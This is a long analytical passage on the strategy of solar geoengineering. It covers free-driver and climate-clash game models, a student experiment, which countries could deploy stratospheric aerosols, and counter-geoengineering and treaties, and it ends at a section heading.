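The figure of 0.4°C is less certain than the argument behind it. The calibration implies that the first degree of cooling costs a little over $4 billion, well below the $18 billion in the detailed engineering study of costs through 2100. Using $18 billion and keeping the benefits unchanged raises the threshold to about 1°C. But the benefits are also small, because in the calibration a country one degree away from its preferred temperature loses only about $9 billion, which is very little for a large economy. If the loss were $100 billion and the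 cost $18 billion, the threshold would be below 0.2°C.

In this model, no cost could push the threshold above 2.1°C, because if the disagreement were larger than that, B would want a warmer planet and would not cool whatever the cost. A high cost would still limit the damage because the free driver would cool less. For example, if θ were 0.5, A would close only a third of its gap.

With more than two countries, others may cool alongside the free driver. Heyen and colleagues show that as disagreement grows, countries drop out of the cooling one by one, starting with those that want the least. If the worked example included a third country that wanted 2°C of cooling, A's 1.5°C would not be enough for it, so it would cool too. A would then cool by 1.1°C and the third country by 0.6°C, for a total of 1.7°C. A would pay less and get more cooling than it did alone, while B would be worse off. A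 group of hot countries could therefore overshoot by more than any one of them would alone, without any agreement between them.

The model leaves out much of what might restrain a government. Temperature represents every effect on the climate, including rainfall, and the countries play the game only once. B can't threaten trade sanctions, withdraw from other agreements or offer A something in return for restraint. The result is best read as showing how cheap cooling affects governments' incentives when nothing else restrains them.

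### A test with students

A common doubt about models like this is whether people would be so selfish. In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested the free-driver prediction in a laboratory at the University of Bologna. They ran six sessions with 24 students each, who earned about €20 on average. In the instructions, they called the cooling "production" and never mentioned climate change.

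The students worked in teams of two, partly because teams tend to act more rationally than individuals and partly to imitate, very roughly, how a country reaches a decision. Each team chatted for a minute or two and had to agree on a number. They played the first 10 rounds in pairs of teams. They played the last 15 in groups of six teams, with no communication between teams.

In each group, two teams did best if total production was 2, two if it was 6 and two if it was 10. Everyone could see these ideal totals. In each round, a team started with 150 tokens and could produce up to 15 units. It paid 4 tokens for each unit it produced and lost 10 for each unit by which the group's total missed its ideal, in either direction. A team whose ideal was 10 would spend 4 tokens to save 10 tokens with each unit, so it would keep producing until the total reached 10. The group as a whole would earn the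 most at a total of 6.

In half of the sessions, teams could only add to the total, as in the cooling-only model. The six groups in those sessions produced an average total of 9.8, just under the 10 that theory predicts. The teams that wanted 10 produced 86 per cent of it. The table compares average earnings per round with the earnings the payoff rule gives for no production and for the predicted total.

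| Team's ideal total | If nobody produced | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 70 | 70 |
| 6 | 90 | 110 | 109 |
| 10 | 50 | 130 | 115 |

Total earnings came to 82 per cent of the best possible amount, a little below the predicted 87 per cent but above the 75 per cent the group would have earned if nobody had produced anything. Compared with no production, the teams that wanted 2 lost nearly half their earnings, but the teams that wanted 6 earned more, even though total production was well above their ideal.

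Free drivers also produced less when another team wanted the same total. Teams that wanted a total of 10 produced an average of 8.4 in pairs, where no other team shared their target, and 4.2 each in groups of six, where one did. In 37 per cent of cases, the two teams split the work exactly in half.

The experiment makes it harder to argue that ordinary fairness would hold a free driver back. The teams that wanted 10 went ahead even though they could see exactly how much the others would lose. But they didn't have to deal with the others as neighbours or in later disputes, and no one could bargain, complain or impose sanctions. The experiment also assigned the students their preferences, so the results don't show how far apart real governments are. In the other three sessions, teams could subtract from the total as well as add to it, and the results were very different.

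### China acting alone in a simulation

*SolACE* (Meier and Traeger, 2022) derives countries' preferences from a model that links the economies of 12 regions to the climate. How much cooling a region wants depends on the damage it expects from warming and from the cooling itself. Only the United States and China can cool the planet or take countermeasures. The other ten regions can respond only by changing their emissions.

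In the main simulation, China ends up as the only country using geoengineering. It injects about 6 million tonnes of sulfur a year from 2022, rising to about 10 million by the end of the century (equivalent to 12 to 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide). Warming in 2100 is 1.5°C, compared with 3°C without the programme. Carbon dioxide keeps building up, so warming continues after 2100 and peaks at 2.2°C around 2165.

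In the model, China reaches the strictest goal of the Paris Agreement purely out of self-interest, and most of the world benefits. By 2100, consumption per person is 2.8 per cent higher in India and 2.2 per cent higher in Africa than without the cooling. Russia is the only region that loses overall. It is worse off until about the middle of the century, and its later gains, discounted to their value today, don't make up for those losses.

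Yet most regions would prefer a smaller programme. In 2025, one more tonne of sulfur from China harms every region except India and Africa. Meier and Traeger describe China as a free driver "on the margin", meaning that it does more than most others want, but nearly all of them would rather have its programme than none. The students who wanted a total of 6 were in the same position as these regions, whereas Country B in the worked example would have been better off with no cooling at all.

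China's role in the simulation follows largely from an assumption. Meier and Traeger assume that each million tonnes of sulfur injected in a year does damage worth 0.1 per cent of a region's income, through effects such as changed rainfall and acid rain. They halve that figure for China alone, to show what happens when one capable country worries less than the others about side-effects. They offer no evidence that China's government thinks this way and call the exercise a proof of concept.

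The simulation also shows that the free driver need not be the country that suffers most from heat. India and Africa would welcome more cooling than China provides, but they cannot supply it in the model. The country that wants the most cooling among those able to act therefore sets the temperature. If India could also act, and the extra cooling cost it little, it would have reason to add to China's programme and lower the temperature further.

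## Which countries could deploy alone

To cool the planet alone, a country would need money, aircraft that nobody has built, airfields in the right places, and a way to keep flying while other governments tried to stop it. The simplest free-driver models consider only whether a country is willing to pay. The World Economic Forum's *Are we at risk from rogue geoengineering?* (2013) cited early studies in which a small fleet of aircraft offset about half of the warming so far for $1 billion to $2 billion a year, which dozens of governments could afford. If only a few countries could meet all the requirements, the free driver would be whichever of them wanted the most cooling.

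### What a lasting programme needs

The aircraft are the main technical obstacle. In their 2018 study of the first 15 years of a hypothetical programme, Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner found that no existing plane could carry enough material to an altitude of 20 km, so they designed one with advice from aerospace companies. According to Physics World, it would weigh about as much as a large single-aisle airliner but have twice the wing area, twice the thrust and four engines instead of two. Developing the airframe (the plane without its engines) would cost up to $2 billion, and modifying existing engines another $350 million.

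Their programme would begin with eight planes making about 4,000 flights a year. By the fifteenth year, almost 100 planes would make just over 60,000 flights, or about 165 a day. Smith said that other countries would notice even the first year's flights, because airliner-sized planes would be flying unusually high in both hemispheres. Those countries would then have years to respond before the programme reached full size.

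The operator would need secure airfields in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres to cover the whole planet efficiently. Sulfur would be easier to obtain because it is cheap and widely available. The operator would also have to measure the particle layer and adjust the dose, since model estimates differ on how much cooling a given dose would produce. A country without its own satellites might depend on data that other governments could stop sharing.

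A country deploying alone would have to continue for decades. Because the particles last only a year or two, opponents could end the programme without destroying it, by stopping the supply of engine parts or persuading a host country to close an airfield.

### Ten countries with the industry

Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, worked out which countries could meet these requirements in one demanding scenario, in which a country cools the planet by 1°C by 2050, compared with a world without SAI, and then keeps the programme going. The country would need to inject 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulfur a year, with a fleet of between just under a hundred and several hundred planes.

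They identified ten countries that could probably develop the fleet. Each has a leading maker of airframes or engines, but only some have both.

| Country | Leading airframe maker | Leading engine maker | Access to suitable airfields |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes, through projects abroad |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes, but insecure |
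| Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Canada | Yes | No | No |

Only four countries have all three. According to Horton and colleagues, Russia's access to airfields is insecure because it depends on an airbase in Syria and the Wagner mercenary group's presence in Africa. They treat airfields as a minor obstacle, since rich countries such as Germany and Japan could probably negotiate access.

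When Horton (2025) shared the study with an online discussion group in *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering*, the Cornell researcher Douglas MacMartin questioned the inclusion of Canada, India and Brazil. He argued that engines are harder than airframes to develop from scratch and harder to buy from a country that doesn't want to sell them. Smith agreed that fewer countries could make engines and said an earlier draft had discussed the difference.

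Access to aircraft engines matters most for India because it has a strong economic motive for cooling. If India had to import its engines, a few foreign governments could block its programme before the first flight.

The scenario's timetable is also very tight. Cooling by 1°C at the study's rate of about 0.5°C a decade takes 20 years, so the programme would have to start by about 2030. If a fleet takes 10 to 20 years to build, as the Centre for Future Generations estimates, a country that began work at the end of 2026 would have one in 2036 at the earliest.

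Horton and colleagues call the scenario extreme and do not recommend it, but they chose it because some influential commentators have proposed something similar. MacMartin doubted that the pace would be as dangerous as they suggested. The planet is warming by about 0.25°C a decade, so adding 0.5°C of cooling each decade would produce a net cooling of about 0.25°C a decade, roughly the rate at which the temperature has been rising. Horton conceded that the study might have overstated the risk.

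### Why only two might withstand the pressure

Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China could carry out a solar geoengineering programme against strong opposition. They judge a country's ability to resist pressure mainly by its overall power. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy produced about $33 trillion in 2023, the American economy $27 trillion, and India's, the third largest, $13 trillion. The United States spent $916 billion on its military, China about a third as much, and Russia, the next largest spender, $109 billion.

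Horton and colleagues use India to show what the other eight countries would face. China could stop selling India the ingredients its drug industry depends on. India's armed forces rely on Russian equipment and spare parts, and Russia increasingly depends on China. India's digital networks are also vulnerable to cyberattack. They conclude that if the United States and China both opposed an Indian programme, they could almost certainly prevent it.

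The argument is less convincing about the two superpowers. Horton and colleagues say nobody can know in advance whether either could stop the other, so their study supports the narrower claim that each could probably persist if the other did not lead the opposition.

Measures of national power also don't show how much a government would sacrifice over solar geoengineering. When the study appeared, neither the United States nor China had an official position on it. If neither cared much about a programme, the other countries on the list would be freer to start one. The Wire China (2022) judged that the two would probably have to work together to stop a third country, and that their cooperation was inadequate.

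Horton and colleagues support their argument with examples from the Cold War. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join but eventually stopped too. The researchers treat this as evidence of what two superpowers can achieve when they agree.

The same history shows how long weaker countries can hold out. France announced the end of its atmospheric tests in 1974, 11 years after the treaty, and China switched to underground testing in 1980, 17 years after it. The United States secretly helped France make the change and may have helped China. A hot country might likewise want something in return for giving up cooling, and 11 years would be long enough for a large programme to change the climate. But a large cooling programme would be easier to disrupt than occasional nuclear tests, because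 it would need flights every day, while a nuclear power can choose when to test.

In another case, the superpowers disagreed over an American plan to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the experiment by sending needles around the planet in the opposite direction. The Americans went ahead in 1963, and the Soviets only protested. That suggests a superpower might ignore a rival's threats, although the Soviets had little reason to risk a war over needles that would disappear within a few years.

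If only the United States and China could set the temperature, the free-driver problem might be milder than in models that include a very hot country. In Rickels and colleagues' working paper, the United States wants less cooling than India. But India could still get the cooling it wants if one superpower supplied the engines and protected it from the other.

### Reasons to hold back

A country that could act alone might still decide against it. Horton (2011) argued in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism* that fear of unilateral action was "largely misplaced". A government that started a programme would soon lose sole control of the result, because other countries could inject particles too. Any country that objected could release black carbon (soot) to cancel the cooling, and might do so anonymously. A government that foresaw these responses would seek agreement before it began.

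Horton returned to the argument in *WEF Warns of Unilateral Deployment* (2013), a blog post responding to a World Economic Forum warning that "a rogue country or even a wealthy individual" might hijack the climate.

Part of this argument conflicts with the free-driver model. If other countries added particles, the country that wanted the most cooling would have less to pay for. It would lose control only if someone could remove the particles or warm the planet back up, and it is far from certain that this would be as easy as Horton assumed.

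Parson (2013), in *Climate Engineering in Global Climate Governance*, thought people had exaggerated the danger from small states and private actors by focusing on cost. A government would also need territory, international standing and enough military force to protect the operation. But "a dozen-odd powerful states" might still be able to act alone. They could also cause a crisis well before deployment by doing research in secret or claiming a legal right to proceed.

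Parson's dozen countries and the ten in the 2025 study are roughly the same group. The number that could deploy alone falls to two only if both superpowers are determined to stop everyone else.

Other sceptics think even a major power would hold back. If India were considering a programme that might change China's weather, the risk of war would give it a strong reason to get China's consent first. This argument is persuasive when the harm is obvious and the country at risk is powerful, but weaker when scientists disagree about the harm or the countries harmed can't retaliate.

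Prestige could also push a government towards acting alone. In *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, Horton (2026) argues that a country might signal its power by running a conspicuous programme that few others could. A government that cared about status might then choose a larger programme than its climate required. According to Lazard, governments and companies are increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage.

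### Coalitions and desperate governments

Countries that could not withstand international pressure alone might withstand it together. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (2018) notes that sanctions or military threats might deter small states, but there might be few ways to stop a powerful state or a determined coalition. Nielsen (2025) includes the European Union among the bodies that could feasibly deploy SAI without global consent. Its members France and Germany have the needed aircraft industry and airfields between them, and its economy is close in size to the United States'.

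A coalition of hot, poorer countries would be in a weaker position. India and Brazil both build airframes, and Brazil has suitable airfields, but neither has a leading engine maker. The coalition would be protected mainly by the economic cost of punishing it, since a country that sanctioned many trading partners at once would damage its own economy more than if it sanctioned only one.

A government that expected severe losses from heat might accept sanctions in exchange for cooling. Suppose 1°C of cooling were worth 2 per cent of India's income, or about $260 billion a year at the 2023 size of its economy. After paying $18 billion for the programme, India would still gain unless foreign pressure cost it more than about $240 billion a year. The greater the damage from warming, the more pressure it would take to dissuade the government.

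Outside pressure could still stop a government desperate enough to accept the consequences, by cutting off the engines and other specialised parts that a high-altitude fleet would need for years. North Korea accepted decades of hardship to build nuclear weapons, but it could do much of that work out of sight. A country building such a fleet couldn't hide the planes once they were flying.

### Smaller and shorter programmes

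The list of capable countries depends heavily on the goal of 1°C by 2050. Horton and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller programme might attract less opposition. It could affect the whole planet's energy balance but still be small enough for its operator to claim it did no significant harm abroad. All ten countries could start one, and the superpowers might not think it worth a confrontation.

Based on the Royal Society's range, a tenth of a degree of cooling would take roughly 0.8 to 1.6 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. A government could begin with less than that and increase the dose slowly, so that no single step seemed to justify a severe response. Other governments might get used to the programme, or treat the first flights as a warning and act early. A free driver that wanted a full degree of cooling would eventually have to expand the programme, and would then face much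 the same opposition as one that had started on a large scale.

A short programme would be easier to sustain under pressure, but it would achieve much less, because the ocean would not have time to cool fully.

Deploying near the poles, where the stratosphere is lower, would make the aircraft problem easier. SRM360 finds that modified existing planes could be used. But airfields would be a bigger problem. In Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), Smith describes a plan that would double the size of airports such as Stockholm, St Petersburg and Anchorage and build new ones in Chile and Argentina. The extra cost would be about $15 billion, which Smith thought only the largest economies could afford.

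The same planes could serve both poles, because each pole needs shading only in its own summer. But no country controls airfields on that list at both ends of the planet. The United States or Russia could deploy over the Arctic from its own territory, but cooling only the northern hemisphere would risk drought in the Sahel. Existing planes would therefore let more countries start deploying, but would not make it easy for one country to run a balanced global programme alone.

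### Balloons and start-ups

The richest individuals and largest companies might be able to pay for SAI, but they would still need a supplier for the planes. Horton and colleagues point out that major aerospace companies depend on their home governments for money and contracts, so they would be very unlikely to build a fleet that those governments opposed. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, a November 2026 article from Harvard's Salata Institute, reported a researcher's finding that rogue players were unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature.

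Balloons might remove the need for aerospace companies. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (2019), Reynolds and Wagner considered a programme in which campaign groups or individuals launched many small high-altitude balloons. They concluded that this appeared technically possible and affordable, and that governments might find it very expensive to control. A government could tolerate or secretly sponsor the launches while denying responsibility.

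If each balloon carried 1 kg of sulfur dioxide, even a tenth of a degree of cooling would take at least 800 million launches a year, or more than 2 million a day. With 50 kg per balloon, it would still take 16 million a year. An effort that large would need factories, gas suppliers and launch crews, which governments could find and regulate. Small groups could cause a diplomatic dispute with far fewer balloons, but they could not control the global temperature.

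Make Sunsets is the closest real example. Its balloons have released far too little to affect the climate but have helped make outdoor releases a political issue. Poulin reports that many American state legislatures introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and deployment.

Stardust Solutions has much more money. It raised $60 million from the investment firm Lowercarbon Capital and other Silicon Valley backers, according to *Solar geoengineering for profit*, a page from the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which campaigns against the technology. That is less than 3 per cent of what Smith and Wagner expected the aircraft to cost to develop, so Stardust's most plausible route to large-scale deployment is to sell particles and expertise to a government.

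Stardust is developing a solid particle to use instead of sulfate. In *From Particles to Policy*, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) describe how similar engineered particles could be traced to their origin, which might help several countries coordinate a programme. But solid particles could clump together. *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* concludes that there may be fewer low-risk ways to run a programme than researchers have assumed, particularly with solids. The Debrief reports that deployment could cost about ten times as much if solid particles required ten times as many flights. Smith and Wagner's programme would then need 600,000 flights a year, making it too expensive for many of the countries that could otherwise afford it.

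## Counter-geoengineering as a reply to unwanted cooling

A country that could not persuade or pressure a free driver into stopping might try to cancel the cooling instead, which researchers call counter-geoengineering. Nobody has the technology to do this, but the prospect of having its cooling cancelled might still deter a government from starting.

A country might want to counteract the cooling if it went far enough to harm the country's climate, as the Earth and space science news magazine Eos noted in 2018. A government might also fear that cooling would weaken emissions cuts and leave the ocean to grow more acidic.

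### Adding heat or removing the particles

Parker, Horton and Keith made the first detailed study of counter-geoengineering in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, which distinguishes two approaches. A countervailing response would leave the cooling particles in place and add something that traps heat, such as a short-lived greenhouse gas. A neutralising response would make the particles fall out of the stratosphere sooner or stop them from reflecting sunlight.

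Countervailing could work against any kind of solar geoengineering, because it only has to add heat. Neutralising would have to be designed for the particular material in the air, but it would undo the original change instead of adding a new one. Parker and colleagues think neutralising would leave less room for miscalculation and look less hostile, so they expect governments to prefer it.

The two approaches would also affect rainfall differently. SAI reduces rainfall more per degree of cooling than greenhouse warming increases it per degree of warming, so using greenhouse warming to cancel SAI would restore the temperature but leave the world drier. A country that opposed cooling because it feared losing monsoon rain might pay for a countervailing programme and still not recover that rain.

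Either approach might prove impractical. Parker and colleagues thought some warming agents looked promising in theory, but too little was known about any of them to assess the risks properly. They also expected that only fairly powerful countries could mount a response, so a small country harmed by cooling would probably need a strong ally.

### Deterring a free driver

Counter-geoengineering might work as a threat even if nobody ever used it. Heyen and colleagues illustrate Parker and colleagues' argument with the payoffs below. Country A wants cooling and country B doesn't.

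| | B does nothing | B counters |
|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |
| A cools | A gets 1, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Suppose A decides first and B responds. If A cools, B will counter, because −1 is better for B than −2. A can foresee this, so it is choosing between −1 if it cools and 0 if it doesn't. It therefore does nothing, and B has stopped the programme without spending anything.

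B's threat to counter A's cooling works only if A believes B would carry it out. That is plausible only if countering would cost B less than the harm it expects from the cooling, though it could cost far more than A spends on the cooling. The side effects would also have to be tolerable, since few governments would believe a threat to use something that might cause mass casualties.

The warming agent would also have to be short-lived. Some industrial greenhouse gases stay in the air for more than 3,000 years, and Parker and colleagues compare large-scale use of one to setting off a "doomsday device". Even the more suitable gases may last too long. One they consider has a lifetime of about five years, compared with one or two for SAI particles. If A gave in and stopped cooling, B's gas would keep heating the planet after the particles had gone.

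A country that could credibly threaten counter-geoengineering would in effect have a veto. It could demand a smaller programme, different placement of the particles or firm commitments to cut emissions. It could also block a programme that nearly every other country wanted, or demand concessions for letting it go ahead.

Heyen and colleagues point out that the deterrent works because B decides after A. Suppose B has to commit first. If B doesn't counter, A cools and B gets −2. If B does counter, A still cools, because cooling gives A −1 and not cooling gives it −2, and B gets −1. B therefore counters, and both end up with −1. The result is the same if they decide simultaneously, because A does better by cooling whether or not B counters.

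In practice, neither country would move last. B could neutralise particles only after A had released them, but A could then release more. Both countries would make repeated releases, which they could increase or reduce over months and years. That makes deterrence less certain than in the version where B moves last, but it also gives the two governments a long time to negotiate.

Deterrence also requires that B would rather not warm the planet if A did not cool it. If B wanted a hotter planet anyway, A would gain nothing by holding back, and the threat would fail regardless of who moved first. The evidence that any country would gain from further warming is weak, which makes deterrence more plausible.

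### The climate clash

If deterrence fails, one country cools the planet, another warms it, and both pay for efforts that largely cancel out. Heyen and colleagues call this equilibrium a climate clash. It arises in the earlier worked example, where A wants the planet 2.25°C cooler, B wants it 0.25°C warmer, and each closes two-thirds of the gap that the other leaves.

Now suppose B can warm the planet at the same cost as A can cool it. The table shows what would happen if they took turns.

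| Step | A cools by | B warms by | Net cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts alone | 1.50°C | 0 | 1.50°C |
| B responds | 1.50°C | 1.17°C | 0.33°C |
| A responds | 2.28°C | 1.17°C | 1.11°C |
| B responds | 2.28°C | 1.69°C | 0.59°C |
| Neither wants to change | 2.90°C | 2.10°C | 0.80°C |

In the model both countries choose at once, so they go straight to the last row. With θ as the ratio of b to c (2 in this example) and T̄ as the average of the two preferred changes (−1°C), their choices are

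gA = θT̄/(2θ + 1) − θ × disagreement = −0.4 − 2.5 = −2.9

gB = θT̄/(2θ + 1) + θ × disagreement = −0.4 + 2.5 = 2.1

and their payoffs are

A: −(−2.25 + 0.8)² − 0.5 × 2.9² = −6.31

B: −(0.25 + 0.8)² − 0.5 × 2.1² = −3.31

The final temperature is close to the pair's optimum of 0.89°C of cooling, but their efforts total 5°C for a net change of only 0.8°C, at a cost of 4.2 units to A and 2.2 to B. If each had cooled by 0.4°C instead, the temperature would have been the same and the cost to each would have been 0.08 units.

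B is slightly worse off than when it could not respond and its payoff was −3.06. It would still choose to warm, because once A is cooling by 2.9°C, any other choice would leave B worse off. In the two-country model, a clash always hurts the free driver and lowers the combined payoff. It also hurts B whenever θ is above about 1.62, as it is in this example and in Heyen and colleagues' estimate for the real world. *Contesting the climate* (Bas and Mahajan, 2020) likewise found that opposing programmes can be very wasteful when countries want different temperatures.

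### Two treaties that beat the clash

The clash is so bad for both countries that they have a reason to negotiate. Heyen and colleagues consider two agreements. Under a deployment treaty, each country cools by the amount that maximises their combined payoff, here 0.44°C. Under a moratorium, neither cools nor warms.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cools alone | −1.69 | −3.06 | −4.75 |
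| Climate clash | −6.31 | −3.31 | −9.62 |
| Deployment treaty | −1.95 | −1.40 | −3.35 |
| Moratorium | −5.06 | −0.06 | −5.12 |

While B has no way to warm the planet, A rejects both treaties because it does better alone. Once B can warm the planet, refusing to cooperate leads to a clash in which A cools the planet and B warms it, and both countries prefer either treaty to that outcome.

Country A prefers the deployment treaty, and country B prefers the moratorium. The model cannot determine which treaty they sign, so Heyen and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule that countries sign the moratorium when they find both treaties acceptable but rank them differently. The researchers reason that doing nothing is a natural default, and that people may judge a harmful intervention more severely than a harmful failure to intervene.

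Under that rule the countries avoid the clash, but their combined payoff is −5.12, worse than the −4.75 when A cooled alone. Compared with that earlier outcome, B gains 3 units and A loses about 3.4. The deployment treaty would have raised the combined payoff to −3.35. In this example, whether B's ability to warm the planet benefits the pair depends on how they choose between the treaties.

The rule is a reasonable guess, but it could fail if countries can make side payments. In a move from the moratorium to the deployment treaty, A would gain 3.11 units and B would lose 1.33, so both would be better off if A paid B any amount between the two. Heyen and colleagues leave out side payments because voters and politicians often oppose them.

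### How much the countries disagree

The outcome depends on the level of disagreement, measured as half the gap between the two preferred temperatures. The next table applies Heyen and colleagues' formulas to their real-world estimates.

| Disagreement | If countries can only cool | If they can also warm | Effect on combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4°C | Both cool | Both cool | None |
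| 0.4 to 0.9°C | A cools alone | Climate clash | Worse |
| 0.9 to 1.0°C | A cools alone | Deployment treaty | Better |
| 1.0 to 1.8°C | Deployment treaty | Deployment treaty | None |
| 1.8 to 2.0°C | Deployment treaty | Moratorium | Worse |
| 2.0 to 2.9°C | A cools alone | Moratorium | Worse |
| Above 2.9°C | A cools alone | Moratorium | Better |

The countries clash when they disagree only moderately. Each would spend more on a clash if they disagreed more, so a large disagreement makes a clash too expensive for either to accept. When the disagreement is smaller, B can get close to the temperature it wants at little cost and has less reason to sign a treaty.

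Heyen and colleagues give two examples of real disagreement, 3°C and 1.5°C. At 3°C, the threat of warming replaces a free driver with a moratorium, which is slightly better for the pair, but at 1.5°C the threat changes nothing.

These boundaries depend heavily on the estimates used. If the first degree of cooling cost $18 billion instead of about $4 billion, and warming cost the same as cooling, countries would clash over any disagreement from about 1°C to 3.4°C, which includes both examples. If a country also lost $100 billion from being one degree away from its preferred temperature, instead of $9 billion, the range would shrink to between 0.2 and 0.4°C. The model is more useful for showing how a clash could happen than for predicting whether one would.

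### What it costs to warm the planet

So far, warming has cost the same as cooling. The next table returns to the worked example and changes only the cost of warming.

| Cost of warming compared with cooling | A cools by | B warms by | A's payoff in the clash | B's payoff in the clash | Treaties both prefer to the clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 4.2°C | 4.0°C | −13.18 | −1.79 | Both |
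| The same | 2.9°C | 2.1°C | −6.31 | −3.31 | Both |
| 5 times | 1.9°C | 0.6°C | −2.74 | −3.34 | Deployment treaty only |
| 50 times | 1.5°C | 0.1°C | −1.79 | −3.10 | Neither |

A and B do best as a pair when warming costs five times as much as cooling. B can then do enough damage to make A compromise, but not enough to make A give up cooling altogether. When warming is cheap, A would accept a moratorium to avoid a clash. When warming costs 50 times as much as cooling, B's threat is too weak to change what A does.

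Heyen and colleagues found the same pattern across a wider range of cases. A country in B's position would still want the cheapest warming method, because it does best under a moratorium. Research that made deliberate warming cheaper could therefore help that country while making a good agreement less likely.

### More than two countries

A lone opponent is in a weaker position when several countries want cooling. Suppose a third country that wants 2°C of cooling joins the worked example. In a clash, A cools by 2.2°C and the third country by 1.7°C. B warms by 2.8°C, more than before, but still ends up with 1.1°C of net cooling, and its payoff falls to −5.82.

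A now shares the work, so its payoff in the clash is −3.68, better than the −5.06 it would get from a moratorium. B can therefore no longer make A give up cooling by threatening a clash. All three countries would still prefer a deployment treaty to the clash, but that preference alone would not hold the treaty together, because one country might do better by leaving while the other two carried on.

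Heyen and colleagues also simulated seven countries, one of which, the free driver, wanted much more cooling than the other six. It was reluctant to join a treaty with all of them, because each member's payoff would count equally and the other six would outweigh its own. It was more willing to form a smaller coalition with some of them, and the ability to warm the planet made such coalitions stable over a wider range of disagreement.

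### When students could warm as well as cool

In half of the Bologna sessions, Abatayo and colleagues let each team subtract up to 15 units from the group's total as well as add to it. In theory, the teams that wanted a total of 10 would each add 15 units, the teams that wanted 2 would each subtract 15, and the teams that wanted 6 would add 6 between them. The total would be 6, the best for the group, but reaching it would take 66 units of effort instead of the 6 needed. The wasted effort would cut earnings to about two-thirds of the maximum.

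The average total was 5.97, almost exactly as predicted, but totals varied widely. The total was 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds, zero or less in about 23 per cent, and 15 or more in about 16 per cent. Groups earned just 34 per cent of the best possible amount, less than half of what they would have earned by producing nothing.

Every type of team earned less than in the cooling-only sessions. The average fell from 70 tokens to 33 for teams that wanted 2, from 109 to 67 for those that wanted 6, and from 115 to 23 for the former free drivers.

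Wasted effort explained only a third of the loss, and the rest came from missing the best total. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that many teams avoided extreme choices to keep the contest from escalating, which made the total harder for other teams to predict. The groups improved with practice but never solved the problem. When only two teams played, they lost much less by missing the best total. Some of the noise may have come from within the teams, since partners failed to agree on a number more often in these sessions than in the cooling-only ones.

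Teams could not talk to each other or sign treaties, so the experiment does not test whether a threat would have deterred anyone. But it suggests a clash could be worse than the model predicts. The students saw the exact total after every round, while real governments would have to distinguish the effects of each other's programmes from natural swings in temperature.

### Loosening the assumptions

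In Heyen and colleagues' model, the first small amount of warming costs almost nothing, so B responds to even slightly too much cooling. A real programme would need research, equipment and a willingness to anger the other country. In the range where their estimates predict a clash, B would save between nothing and about $5 billion a year by initially responding to A's cooling. Modest start-up costs or a diplomatic dispute could easily outweigh that, so the model probably predicts a clash too often when disagreement is small. In Meier and Traeger's simulation, the United States could take countermeasures against China but does not.

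Countries also deal with each other more than once. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (Lehmann, 2022) models two countries that can keep a treaty for as long as they like, but if either breaks it, both return to the clash forever. The most stable treaty produces the same temperature as the clash at a much lower cost. Lehmann found that treaties become less stable when countries think intervention is riskier, because they would then intervene less in a clash, which makes the punishment for breaking the treaty milder.

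This effect is small in Lehmann's model. His equations imply that the most stable treaty holds as long as each country values the next period at least z/(3z + 2) times as much as the present one, where z is the perceived risk. That fraction is always below one-third, and most governments value next year more than that. But the model assumes that countries notice cheating at once and never forgive it. A government that could cheat unnoticed for several years would have more reason to try.

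The models also assume that each country knows what the other wants. But B would have reason to exaggerate how much the cooling hurt it, and A would have reason to suspect a bluff. If the payoffs in the deterrence table measured real gains and losses, A would go ahead whenever it thought the chance of a response was below 50 per cent. Parker and colleagues warn that each side might keep escalating in the hope that the other would back down, even after both programmes had begun.

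Using only average temperature is another simplification, because the warming and cooling would largely cancel out, but any harm to health or the ozone layer from the two sets of materials could add up. A clash would also make a sudden interruption more dangerous. In the worked example, if A's programme stopped completely while B's continued, the planet would eventually warm by 2.9°C, compared with 1.5°C if A had been cooling alone. If B's programme failed, the planet would cool by a further 2.1°C. Heyen and colleagues therefore regard their estimate of the damage from a clash as a minimum.

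B might instead impose sanctions or attack the aircraft. Bas and Mahajan's model includes military force alongside cooling and warming. If B had an easier way to stop A, it would have less use for counter-geoengineering. A might also use force against B's warming programme.

### Whether the threat rules out cooling

A country that planned to cool the planet against the wishes of a rival capable of counter-geoengineering would have good reason to reconsider. But in Heyen and colleagues' model, cooling stops completely only under a moratorium. Under a deployment treaty, the threat of counter-geoengineering helps to produce a programme that both countries accept, and even in a clash the planet ends up cooler. The models therefore support only part of the case made by some critics, who argue that this threat outweighs the technical promise and low cost of cooling and would make emissions cuts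 and carbon removal more workable.

The comparison with emissions cuts also leaves out that they have their own free-rider problem and would lower temperatures more slowly. A dispute over cooling would not make either problem easier to solve.

The threat of counter-geoengineering is still hypothetical because nobody has developed the technology. But a free driver would need years to build its fleet, and its rivals could use that time to look for a way to cancel the cooling.

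## Stopping a programme by force or sabotage

A government that could not counteract a rival's cooling might instead try to ground the aircraft releasing the particles. That would take no new climate technology, because the particles fall out of the stratosphere by themselves. The government's gain would depend mainly on how much warming the particles had been masking.

### How fast the warming would return

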